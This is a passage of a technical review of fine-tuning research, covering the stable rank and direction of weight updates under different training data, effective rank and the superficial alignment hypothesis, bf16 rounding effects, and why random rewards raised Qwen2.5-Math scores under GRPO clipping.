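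The instruction update's distance from noise is not by itself evidence of an effect specific to instruction tuning, because the Wikipedia and code updates are just as far from noise. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the three updates differ by less than 0.005, and the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. On SmolLM2, the training data does affect stable rank. The updates differ by 0.005 or more, while a second seed changes the stable rank by at most 0.0003. But the instruction update's stable rank lies between those of the Wikipedia and code updates, so it would not show that the update came from instruction tuning.

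The token-matched code runs took far fewer optimizer steps than the others, which might have hidden a difference. In Altaf's step-matched code runs, the stable rank rose to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2, further from the instruction update on both models. The close agreement on Qwen thus depends partly on matching tokens, since code and instructions differ by 0.017 when steps are matched, about twelve times the largest difference between seeds. But instructions and Wikipedia are still close, and their runs took similar numbers of steps on Qwen (1,840 and 1,910).

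Released models show no consistent mark of instruction tuning either. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of official checkpoints with up to 8 billion weights, and the stable rank of every update was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a less concentrated update than the code version (0.280 against 0.194), but the order is reversed for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.051 against 0.191). These pairs differ in the amount of training as well as its content, so they are weaker evidence than the matched runs.

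The directions of an update depend on the data much more than its shape does. Two updates can be compared by treating each as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two instruction runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.189 on Qwen and 0.420 on SmolLM2. Between instruction and Wikipedia runs, the cosine was 0.006 on Qwen and 0.004 on SmolLM2. Shared examples could explain some of the agreement between seeds, since the two instruction runs on Qwen had 19% of their data in common. But the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen shared only 1% and still had a cosine of 0.080.

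### Text in scrambled word order

Scrambling the words of an article removes its grammar and argument but preserves how often each word occurs and which words occur in the same article. The scrambled text therefore keeps some content, but there is far less to learn from it. Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, with less than half the stable rank of any ordered text. The strongest direction held 9% of the update's energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2, compared with 4% and 10% for ordered Wikipedia.

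A larger update cannot be the reason on Qwen, because the scrambled and ordered versions moved the weights almost equally far (12.3 and 12.1). The model fit the scrambled text much worse, with an average training loss of 5.40, against 2.23 for the ordered text. Altaf tested whether the update mainly makes frequent words more likely, since word frequency is one of the few useful things a model can learn from scrambled text. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest direction of the scrambled-text update lined up with word frequency, with an average correlation of 0.33. But the correlation was also 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code, so word frequency doesn't explain why scrambled text is different. The result remains unexplained, and it is based on one run per model.

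Even so, concentration isn't reliable evidence that a model has learned something specific. Relying on a single control is also risky. A researcher who had only the scrambled-text run would have found the instruction update unusually diffuse and might have credited this to the instructions. Adding ordered Wikipedia as a second control shows that the scrambled-text update is unusually concentrated.

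### Preference pairs with a random half swapped

The DPO experiment isolates the target signal better because its control trains on the same text as the real run. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. The real run reached 65% accuracy on held-out pairs and the control 51%, but these figures come from only about 190 pairs, and a second real run reached 74%.

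The updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 0.053 for the first real run and 0.055 for the control, compared with 0.436 for noise. The 0.002 difference between the first real run and the control is larger than the 0.001 between the two real runs, but much smaller than the difference between any of them and noise. Altaf also could not tell the control from the real runs by comparing the spaces spanned by the 16 strongest output directions in each matrix. On a scale where identical spaces score 1, the first real run's overlap was 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with the second real run.

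The reason is probably that swapping a pair reverses the push it gives to the weights. An update and its exact opposite have the same singular values and span the same spaces, so no measure that ignores sign can distinguish them. The cosine keeps the sign, and it does tell the runs apart:

| Runs compared | Cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|
| First real run and second real run | 0.084 | 16% |
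| First real run and half-swapped control | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second real run and half-swapped control | 0.001 | 16% |

The gap between 0.084 and 0.001 does not by itself show an effect of learning preferences, because the shared pairs affect the two comparisons differently, even though both involve runs with 16% of their pairs in common. In the two real runs, every shared pair has the same label and pushes both updates in the same direction, even if the model learns nothing from it beyond that one pair. When a real run is compared with the control, about half the shared pairs push the updates in opposite directions, so the effects of the shared pairs tend to cancel. Common training material can also raise the cosine by itself, since the control has a higher cosine, 0.040, with the real run that used all of the control's pairs. Comparing two real runs with no pairs in common would be a better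 test.

The real preference signal was also modest. DPO's loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, before the model has shifted toward either answer in a pair. The first real run's loss averaged 0.69, so the model had moved only slightly toward the preferred answers for much of the training. Stronger preference training might affect the shape of the update more visibly. Altaf had one half-swapped run, on one model, and limits the conclusion to the strength of learning reached in the matching run with real preferences.

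A larger experiment with a different target supports the distinction between shape and direction. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful requests, with answers that either complied or refused. Each pair of runs used the same requests in the same order, with the same harmless examples and random seed. The team scored each update by its position relative to reference updates from runs with known targets. A randomly chosen compliance update scored above a randomly chosen refusal update 98.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measures of shape gave 68%, and the size of the update alone gave 74%.

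*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) appears to contradict this. In a preliminary test, measures such as stable rank perfectly separated adapters trained to prefer harmful answers from adapters trained to prefer unhelpful ones. But the test used only six adapters, four of one kind and two of the other. The two kinds were also trained on different texts, so the difference between them might reflect the texts rather than the preferences. Ruling this out would take a control like the half-swapped one, which changes the labels but not the texts.

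Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, suggest that the few strong directions in a preference update may come from consistent preferences. They corrupted the training data by giving prompts the answer pairs of other prompts. The models' accuracy fell sharply when all the data was corrupted, but they did not measure the effect on the singular values. Swapping half the labels is a different kind of corruption, but in Altaf's run it left the strong directions about as strong as before. At least in that model, such directions can form without a consistent preference.

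### Effective rank and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples or how few changed parameters suffice to adapt a model. Wu and colleagues added evidence from the effective rank of the weights. The effective rank of one Qwen3-14B matrix, for instance, was 935 both before and after post-training. Across their models, effective rank stayed at about 85% of the maximum.

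The obvious control is to change the weights by the same amount at random. Altaf compared real and random updates on seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, where the real updates were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. Neither kind of update changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. One reason to expect something like this is that adding an update to a matrix can shift each singular value by no more than the update's largest singular value. If the update is small compared with the weights, the large singular values barely move, but we can't tell from this bound alone what happens to the small ones.

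Random updates can still ruin a model. In the GSM8K test on Qwen3-0.6B, they reduced accuracy from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. In one version of that test, Altaf gave the noise the same singular values as the real update but random directions, and accuracy still fell to 5.8%. The real update's usefulness therefore does not come from its singular values. Part of the drop came from answers that ran past the length limit, but among answers that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the unchanged model.

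The hypothesis therefore loses one piece of evidence, but it could still be true. This loss does not affect evidence from the models' outputs or from how few examples they need.

The real updates did differ from noise in one respect: they changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less. So post-training affects the weights in a structured way, but this is visible only in comparison with the random update. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) used the same kind of control on models for satellite images and found, by contrast, that fine-tuning disturbed the dominant directions of the pretrained weights more than noise of equal size did. On a scale where higher values mean less disturbance, attention matrices averaged 0.388 after fine-tuning and 0.667 after noise.

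*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) helps explain why effective rank misses the changes that most improve a model. Qi, Tang and Zhu split each post-training update into a part that rescales the pretrained singular values and parts that change which inputs a matrix connects to which outputs. They removed the rescaling part and tested the models on mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the model, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the score with the full update. The exception was a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. Effective rank is computed from singular values alone, so it cannot reflect changes in the connections, which produced most of the gains.

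Noise can do less damage than it did in Altaf's test, which covered one small model and one benchmark. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight to models of various sizes. The larger the model, the more often the noise improved its score on a given task. They could match ordinary post-training by trying many random changes, keeping the best and letting the resulting models vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and obtained similar ones with the weights frozen, by adding random numbers to the model's output scores. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. Altaf's badly damaged model is still enough of a counterexample to rule out effective rank as a measure of depth.

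Wu and colleagues also built a method that keeps an update's strongest directions, up to its effective rank, and shrinks the rest. In their tests, this slightly improved the average score of all seven models. On Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 98.9% of the update's energy unchanged. Altaf found no effect on single-answer accuracy on GSM8K (0.0 points, 95% interval −0.8 to +0.8).

He then tried a much stronger version of the edit, with a cutoff based on stable rank, and compared it with a control that shrank the whole update uniformly to the same size. The targeted edit gained 0.6 points, within the margin of error, while uniform shrinking gained 3.4. Choosing directions by their strength therefore added nothing on this benchmark. Uniform shrinking did not help on every benchmark, however. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered average accuracy by about 3 points, though the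 interval just included zero.

Wu and colleagues reported their largest gain for this model on GPQA-Diamond, from 23.7% to 28.8%. They used a mild version of the edit, which shrinks the weaker directions to 80% of their strength. With the same setting, Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +3.9. A small benefit remains possible, and this is not an exact replication because his prompts and limit on answer length were different.

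### Updates smaller than the rounding error

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears when the weight is stored this way. For example, a weight of 0.5 that training moves to 0.501 is still 0.5 in the released file. In his first round of experiments, Altaf kept the weights in bf16 during training, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. He discarded those runs and repeated the training with 32-bit weights.

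Rounding can also make an update seem to have more directions than training gave it. The errors at different weights are nearly independent of one another, so together they resemble noise, and noise uses almost every direction. To gauge this, Altaf simulated the rounding error for each matrix and took its largest singular value as a floor. Rounding alone cannot produce a direction stronger than that. The floor matters most for OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training:

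| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | Update size relative to weights | Weights with no change | Threshold count | Directions above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0% | 0.939 | not computed |
| DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 0.908 | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 52% | 0.922 | 3% |

By the threshold count, the reinforcement-learning update uses 92% of the available directions, but only 3% are stronger than rounding could produce. Some of the weaker directions may also be real, because the simulation overstates the effect of rounding. It treats the errors in the two checkpoints as independent, but a weight that barely moves is often rounded to the same value both times. The released files are not enough to identify which weaker directions are real. The update's very low stable rank, 0.013, is equally hard to interpret, since it may reflect a few real directions on top of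 rounding noise.

The same caution applies to the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for reinforcement-learning updates, if the checkpoints were stored in bf16. Rounding also makes such updates look sparse, although *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that precision alone does not explain where the changes appear.

The OLMo 2 stage is the only reinforcement learning in Altaf's study. His own training runs used no rewards, and were limited to models of at most half a billion weights and a few million tokens. The study therefore has no reinforcement learning equivalent of the half-swapped labels. That experiment would train a model once on correct rewards and once on random ones, and store both sets of weights precisely enough to compare the updates.

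## Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues carried out part of that experiment in 2025, comparing the two models' scores and written answers but not their weights.

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. The training problems came from the public DeepScaleR collection. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and GRPO used those 1,024 answers for eight weight updates. Clipping took effect once a token's probability had changed by 20%, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run took about a day on eight GPUs.

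The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. These were the gains after 300 steps:

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | those matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| One example | those matching the true answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
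| Wrong labels | those matching a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | each answer with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | those containing a non-empty box | 13.8 |

The random reward is the only control that carries no information about correctness. The majority-vote labels came from 64 answers per problem, collected before training and never updated. They carry a good deal of information about correctness, because a model's most common answer is often right. The one-example run has a real target signal for only one problem. As described earlier, wrong labels leak information through near-miss answers, and the format reward leaks it through the boxed final result.

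The format reward carries some information but produced the smallest gain, so the gains do not simply follow the amount of information in the reward. The order also depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format run scored 71.4% and the random run 65.0%. By step 300 the format run had fallen to about 63% and the random run had risen to about 71%.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a random reward. At 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded answer, so on average about one problem per step provides a training signal. At a probability of zero, the weights cannot update, and the score did not change.

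The gains varied more on AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards 10.2. On the 2025 problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller changes mean little. The 2025 problems are newer than the model's training data, and Shao and colleagues suspect that they are less like what the model learned in pretraining, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains on older tests to contamination.

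### Llama and OLMo models

Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family and two OLMo 2 models. Spurious rewards almost never improved models outside the Qwen family and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and improved only with correct rewards, by 15.5 points. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved only with informative rewards, by just over 7 points.

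A low starting score cannot be the whole reason. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2%, almost the same as the Llama model, and random rewards still improved it, though only after about 100 steps.

On the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly raised the score, so the evidence that coin-flip rewards help comes from the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Clay and colleagues later reproduced the effect on the larger Qwen2.5-Math model, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but found no such improvement on OLMo 3.

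Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including correct ones. Such a model can't serve as a test, because a control that barely improves is uninformative when the real run barely improves too.

### Python that nobody runs

To find out why the families differ, Shao and colleagues read the models' answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. They call this code reasoning. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program and then the output it predicted, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

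Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Whether the model writes code depends on how the problem is worded. In the examples Shao and colleagues show, it still wrote code when they changed the numbers in a problem, but worked in plain language when they retold the problem as a story about counting objects. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining data contained many math problems solved with code.

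Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%. How much of the gain could this explain? Suppose that code answers and plain answers each kept their original accuracy and only their proportions changed. The score would then rise by

$$(0.956 - 0.650) \times (60.9 - 28.0) \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

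which is about half of the 21.4. This is a rough estimate, because the problems that the model first answered in plain language may differ from the rest. But it suggests that the model also got better at one or both kinds of answer, and not just that it chose the better kind more often.

Correct rewards raised the same score, but partly in a different way. The share of answers that used code rose at first, then fell as the model's accuracy in plain language improved. At step 150, the model trained on correct rewards used code on 237 of the 500 problems, fewer than before training, while the model trained on random rewards used it on 410.

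### Forcing and penalizing code

The amount of code and the score rose together. To test whether the code caused the higher score, Shao and colleagues changed the amount of code directly. In the simplest test, they did no training and made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code before | Usual score | Score with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
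| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15 points and that of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model by 24, but lowered the score of every Llama and OLMo model tested. This is good evidence that writing more code can raise the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores without teaching them anything.

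Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers and got 39.9% of those right. If the opening sentence had only raised the share of answers with code to 100%, the score would have stayed near 40%. The score fell to 22.2%, so the sentence must also have changed how the model worked. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using code more often.

Shao and colleagues then trained models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening. Other models improved little.

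The opposite intervention withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that its gain had depended on code. The wrong-label reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, although its gains on harder tests shrank. Correct rewards also still helped. More code is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a large gain in this model.

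Excluding code also helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model that was bad at code reasoning. It got 21.0% of its answers right when it used code and 40.0% when it didn't. The format and wrong-label rewards had lowered its score, but the same rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when they excluded code.

Shao and colleagues report no such test for random rewards, and it would be hard to design one. A reward given at random but only to answers without Python would no longer be fully random, since it would depend on the answer's style. The best evidence on cause comes from a change to the algorithm. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, the share of answers containing code no longer rose and the score showed no reliable gain.

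Training can also amplify habits other than writing code. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding answers in which no string occurs more than ten times also raised their scores. The same reward did little for other models or made them worse.

### How low was the starting score?

All these gains are measured from a baseline of 49.4%, which the untrained model scored with its official prompt. That score is sensitive to the choice of prompt. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts on the untrained model, and the best was a paragraph of *lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text. With it, the model scored 68.8%, which is 19.4 points higher, without any training or relevant instruction.

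Easier grading doesn't explain much of this. The grading program could read an answer in 84.1% of cases with the placeholder text and 78.9% with the official prompt. With another prompt, it could read an answer in 93.1% of cases, but the score was lower, at 61.6%.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers with official figures and standardized evaluations, and found many of the papers' scores much too low. In some of the papers, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. A review on Graphcore's research blog puts the better estimate of the starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3%. From that score, correct rewards add 14.2 points and random rewards add 6.5. Random rewards would then reproduce less than half of the gain, compared with almost three quarters based on the original figures.

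This subtraction is valid only if the trained models would not also score higher under a better evaluation. Some evidence suggests they would not. When Shao and colleagues trained with different prompts, three led to similar final scores despite different starting scores. Training and a good prompt seem to bring out much the same behavior, so a model already given a good prompt has less to gain from training.

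After 300 steps, the model trained on correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained on random rewards. This difference does not depend on the starting score, so it is more informative here than either model's gain alone.

The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that training can raise a mathematics score considerably in the Qwen2.5-Math family without any signal about which answers are correct. Correct rewards still did better on every test described here, were the only ones that helped OLMo2-7B, and improved the model's plain-language reasoning, not just its use of code. Shao and colleagues suggest more broadly that such training brings out existing abilities instead of teaching new ones, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of computing common in open-source work.

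The cause of the gains is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains mainly to clipping and say that they "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists contamination and the general strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and describes the question as open.

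### What changed in research practice

The result mattered so much because it involved Qwen 2.5. Nathan Lambert, who co-authored the paper, noted in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, on his site Interconnects, that most of the papers questioning what RLVR does had used Qwen 2.5 models. RLVR also produced its largest gains on these models. If random rewards can raise such a model's score by 20 points, a similar rise is weak evidence for any newly proposed reward.

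Shao and colleagues tested this worry on two published methods. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test problems, and the other is the one-example method. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others. The settings may partly explain the failures. Shao and colleagues left out one term of the original one-example method, and their Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the checkpoint released by the method's inventors reached 71.2%.

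In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing a method on several model families and including spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. Testing on a second model family shows whether a gain is specific to Qwen, and a random-reward run shows how much of the gain on a given model depends on the proposed reward.

Other teams have begun to run such controls. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training the base model with random rewards of 0 or 1. No benchmark score improved, and some fell. The Olmo team took this as evidence that no test questions had leaked into the training data. OLMo 2 did not benefit from random rewards either, which weakens this inference. A model without a useful habit to amplify might show no gain even if some test questions had leaked.

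*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the control to test a new method for training software agents. The method adds a second reward, based on a ranking of the agent's attempts, to the usual pass-or-fail reward. The control replaces this second reward with a random number from the same range. The random reward did not raise average accuracy and lowered the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed, while the ranking improved both. Because the control keeps the pass-or-fail reward, it isolates the ranking's contribution but does not measure how much of the remaining gain depends on correct rewards.

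## How a reward without information can still move a model

Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, although the average GRPO update under such rewards should be zero. The weights can still move because individual updates differ from the average and because clipping can shift the average away from zero. Researchers disagree about whether either effect explains the gain.

### Why the average update is zero

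When a model is right more often than not, most of the answers that a coin flip rewards are correct, but so are most of the unrewarded ones, as Shao and colleagues point out. If 12 of 16 answers are right, a fair coin on average rewards 6 right and 2 wrong answers and leaves the same numbers unrewarded. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely, so the effects on correct answers cancel, and the model being mostly right doesn't explain why coin flips help.

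The general argument takes three steps. First, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Second, the coin treats all answers alike, so every advantage has the same expected value, which must then be zero. Third, without clipping, each answer changes the weights by its advantage Â times g, the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. A random reward is independent of the answer, so

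$$E[\hat{A}\,g] = E[\hat{A}]\;E[g] = 0$$

This holds for any probability of reward, not just one half, as long as the current weights don't yet reflect the group's own rewards. So if training reuses a group for several updates, the result is exact only for the first.

With random rewards, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't bias the average GRPO update, because the divided advantages still average zero and are still independent of the answers. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this division ordinarily gives GRPO a small bias. With random rewards, only the clipping in the GRPO formula can bias the average update.

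### Why the weights move anyway

Suppose 10 of a group's 16 answers use Python code, and coin flips assign rewards to 6 of those and 2 of the others. With 8 rewards among 16 answers, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1 and each unrewarded answer gets −1. The advantages of the code answers sum to 6 − 4 = +2, and those of the other answers to 2 − 4 = −2. This update makes code more likely, even though the rewards did not depend on whether an answer used code.

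Other flips would have made code less likely. Over many such groups, the sum for the code answers averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2. A reward that went to exactly the code answers would give a sum of 7.7 every time. A typical random push is therefore about a quarter as strong as the strongest consistent push.

Random updates partly cancel over a run. After n random updates of equal size, a model is typically about √n update lengths from where it started, whereas n updates in the same direction would move it n lengths. The main run by Shao and colleagues made eight updates in each of 300 steps, or 2,400 in all, so random updates alone would move a model about 49 update lengths.

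The average score can change even when the average update to the weights is zero. The score is not a linear function of the weights, so two opposite and equally likely updates can change it by different amounts. If a model starts in an unusually poor state, updates in one direction may raise the score more than the opposite updates lower it.

A control with coin-flip rewards can also do more updating than the run it controls for. With a fair coin and 16 answers, the probability that all rewards in a group are equal, so that the group has no effect, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 33,000. With correct rewards, it depends on how often the model solves the problem:

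| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups of 16 with no gradient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 44.0% |
| 99% | 85.1% |

In a batch of 64 problems that the model solves 95% of the time, about 28 would contribute nothing to the real run, whereas nearly all 64 would contribute to the coin-flip control. The gap widens during training because fewer groups produce a gradient in the real run as the model masters the problems, while the number in the control doesn't fall. Training both for the same number of steps therefore doesn't equalize how much they update the model. A researcher who finds a larger internal change in the control should check how many groups produced a gradient in each run before interpreting the difference.

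### The clipping argument

Clipping depends on ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. At the first of the eight updates in a step, ρ equals 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. Clipping can affect later updates because the earlier ones have changed the probabilities of tokens in the remaining answers.

With a clip range of 0.2, the rule works as follows:

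| Value of ρ | Answers with a positive advantage | Answers with a negative advantage | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | raise the token's probability | have no effect | upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | raise it | lower it | zero |
| Above 1.2 | have no effect | lower it | downward |

Clipping removes one of two opposite pushes that would otherwise cancel. Shao and colleagues derive the average update that remains:

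$$E[\text{update}] = \mu\,E[s\,\nabla\rho], \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -1 & \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Here ∇ρ is the direction that raises the token's probability, and μ is the probability that the advantage is positive times its average size when positive. With a fair coin and 16 answers, μ is about 0.48. The average update pulls each token's probability back toward the range of 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value.

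The effect described so far only holds the model in place. The argument that clipping favors the model's existing habits depends on probabilities being unable to exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never pulls it down. Clipping can only pull it up, after it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and clipping pulls it back from both. Since no token with a probability above about 0.83 can reach its upper limit, Shao and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates its probability on what it already tends to write.

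The paper on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, made this point before the work on random rewards. In a passage quoted on Interconnects, it argues that the upper limit makes it hard for training to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. DAPO therefore raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28.

Judging by these numbers, the effect also appears weak. The limits reset at every step, so a token that gained the full 20% each time would rise from 0.02 to above 0.85 in 21 steps. The upward pull on the token at 0.85 begins only if its probability falls by a fifth within a single step. Experiments are needed to show whether such a small bias matters over hundreds of steps.

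### Two teams switch clipping off

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They disabled it in the code, they enlarged the batch for each update to all 1,024 answers, and they had the model write only 128 answers at a time. The last two methods leave one update per round of answers, so ρ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it. Without clipping, the score averaged over several seeds also showed no meaningful gain.

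The three methods gave different results, though. With changed batch sizes, scores stayed within a narrow range, but those runs also made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why little happened. Disabling clipping in the code kept the full number of updates, and the results varied enormously between seeds, with some runs ending with high scores. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, and it shows that a model can improve a great deal without clipping when trained on random rewards.

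Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with the same model, training problems, learning rate and clip range, but got a different result. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, and at most 0.2%.

They then tightened the clip range to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs for each setting. In each setting, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% whatever the range. Tighter clipping mainly made the successful runs more alike, whereas one would expect it to increase the gain if clipping were the cause. With 8 answers per group instead of 16, most runs improved, but less steadily.

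Different prompts might explain part of the disagreement between the teams. Chen and colleagues write that the earlier experiments left out the usual instruction to box the final answer, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction in their default prompt, so the prompts may not have differed in this way.

Numerical precision is another possible explanation. Petrenko and colleagues show that training software often rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to 16 bits before it computes ρ. The rounding errors make ρ too large on average, so tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. Two teams that both set the clip range to 0.2 may therefore clip differently. Keeping the logarithms in full precision removes the problem.

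### How large can the clipping bias be?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping can't be responsible because it provides no meaningful learning signal. They split each answer's contribution to the training objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that clipping makes at the upper limit. For 4,096-token answers, with clipping active on 0.1% of tokens and the learning rate used in the experiments, they calculate that the average size of the first part is at least 17 times that of the correction.

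The bound covers only the size of the correction, not its sign, so it doesn't support that conclusion on its own. The unclipped part points in random directions and averages zero. If the correction were one seventeenth as large but always pointed the same way, then after n updates it would add up to n/17 times the size of one unclipped update, while the unclipped part would typically add up to √n times that size. The two are equal at n = 17² = 289, and a run of 300 steps makes 2,400 updates, so the correction would typically be the larger of the two for most of the run.

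The real correction may well be much smaller than the bound allows, or less consistent in direction. Finding out would require measuring its signed average. Until then, the runs without clipping are better evidence against the clipping account than the bound is.

### Does GRPO itself cause the drift?

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same zero average to test algorithms. If every answer has the same expected reward, an algorithm that follows the true gradient of the expected reward should leave the score flat when averaged over seeds, so any clear trend must come from something other than that gradient.

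Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with four algorithms, two of which are meant to follow the true gradient. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and uses no clipping. REBEL takes two answers and fits the model so that the difference between their changes in log-probability since the previous round is proportional to the difference in their rewards. Under both, scores stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. The other two algorithms were GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm with the same clipping rule. With random rewards, both could raise or lower the score considerably. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

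This comparison doesn't isolate clipping, since the algorithms differ in other ways too. A second experiment is stronger evidence because it involves no language model, so neither leaked test questions nor a badly chosen prompt can explain the result. An algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, had no tendency to prefer either option, while GRPO drifted toward whichever one it was more likely to choose at the start. GRPO itself must therefore be biased toward likely choices, as Shao and colleagues had argued.

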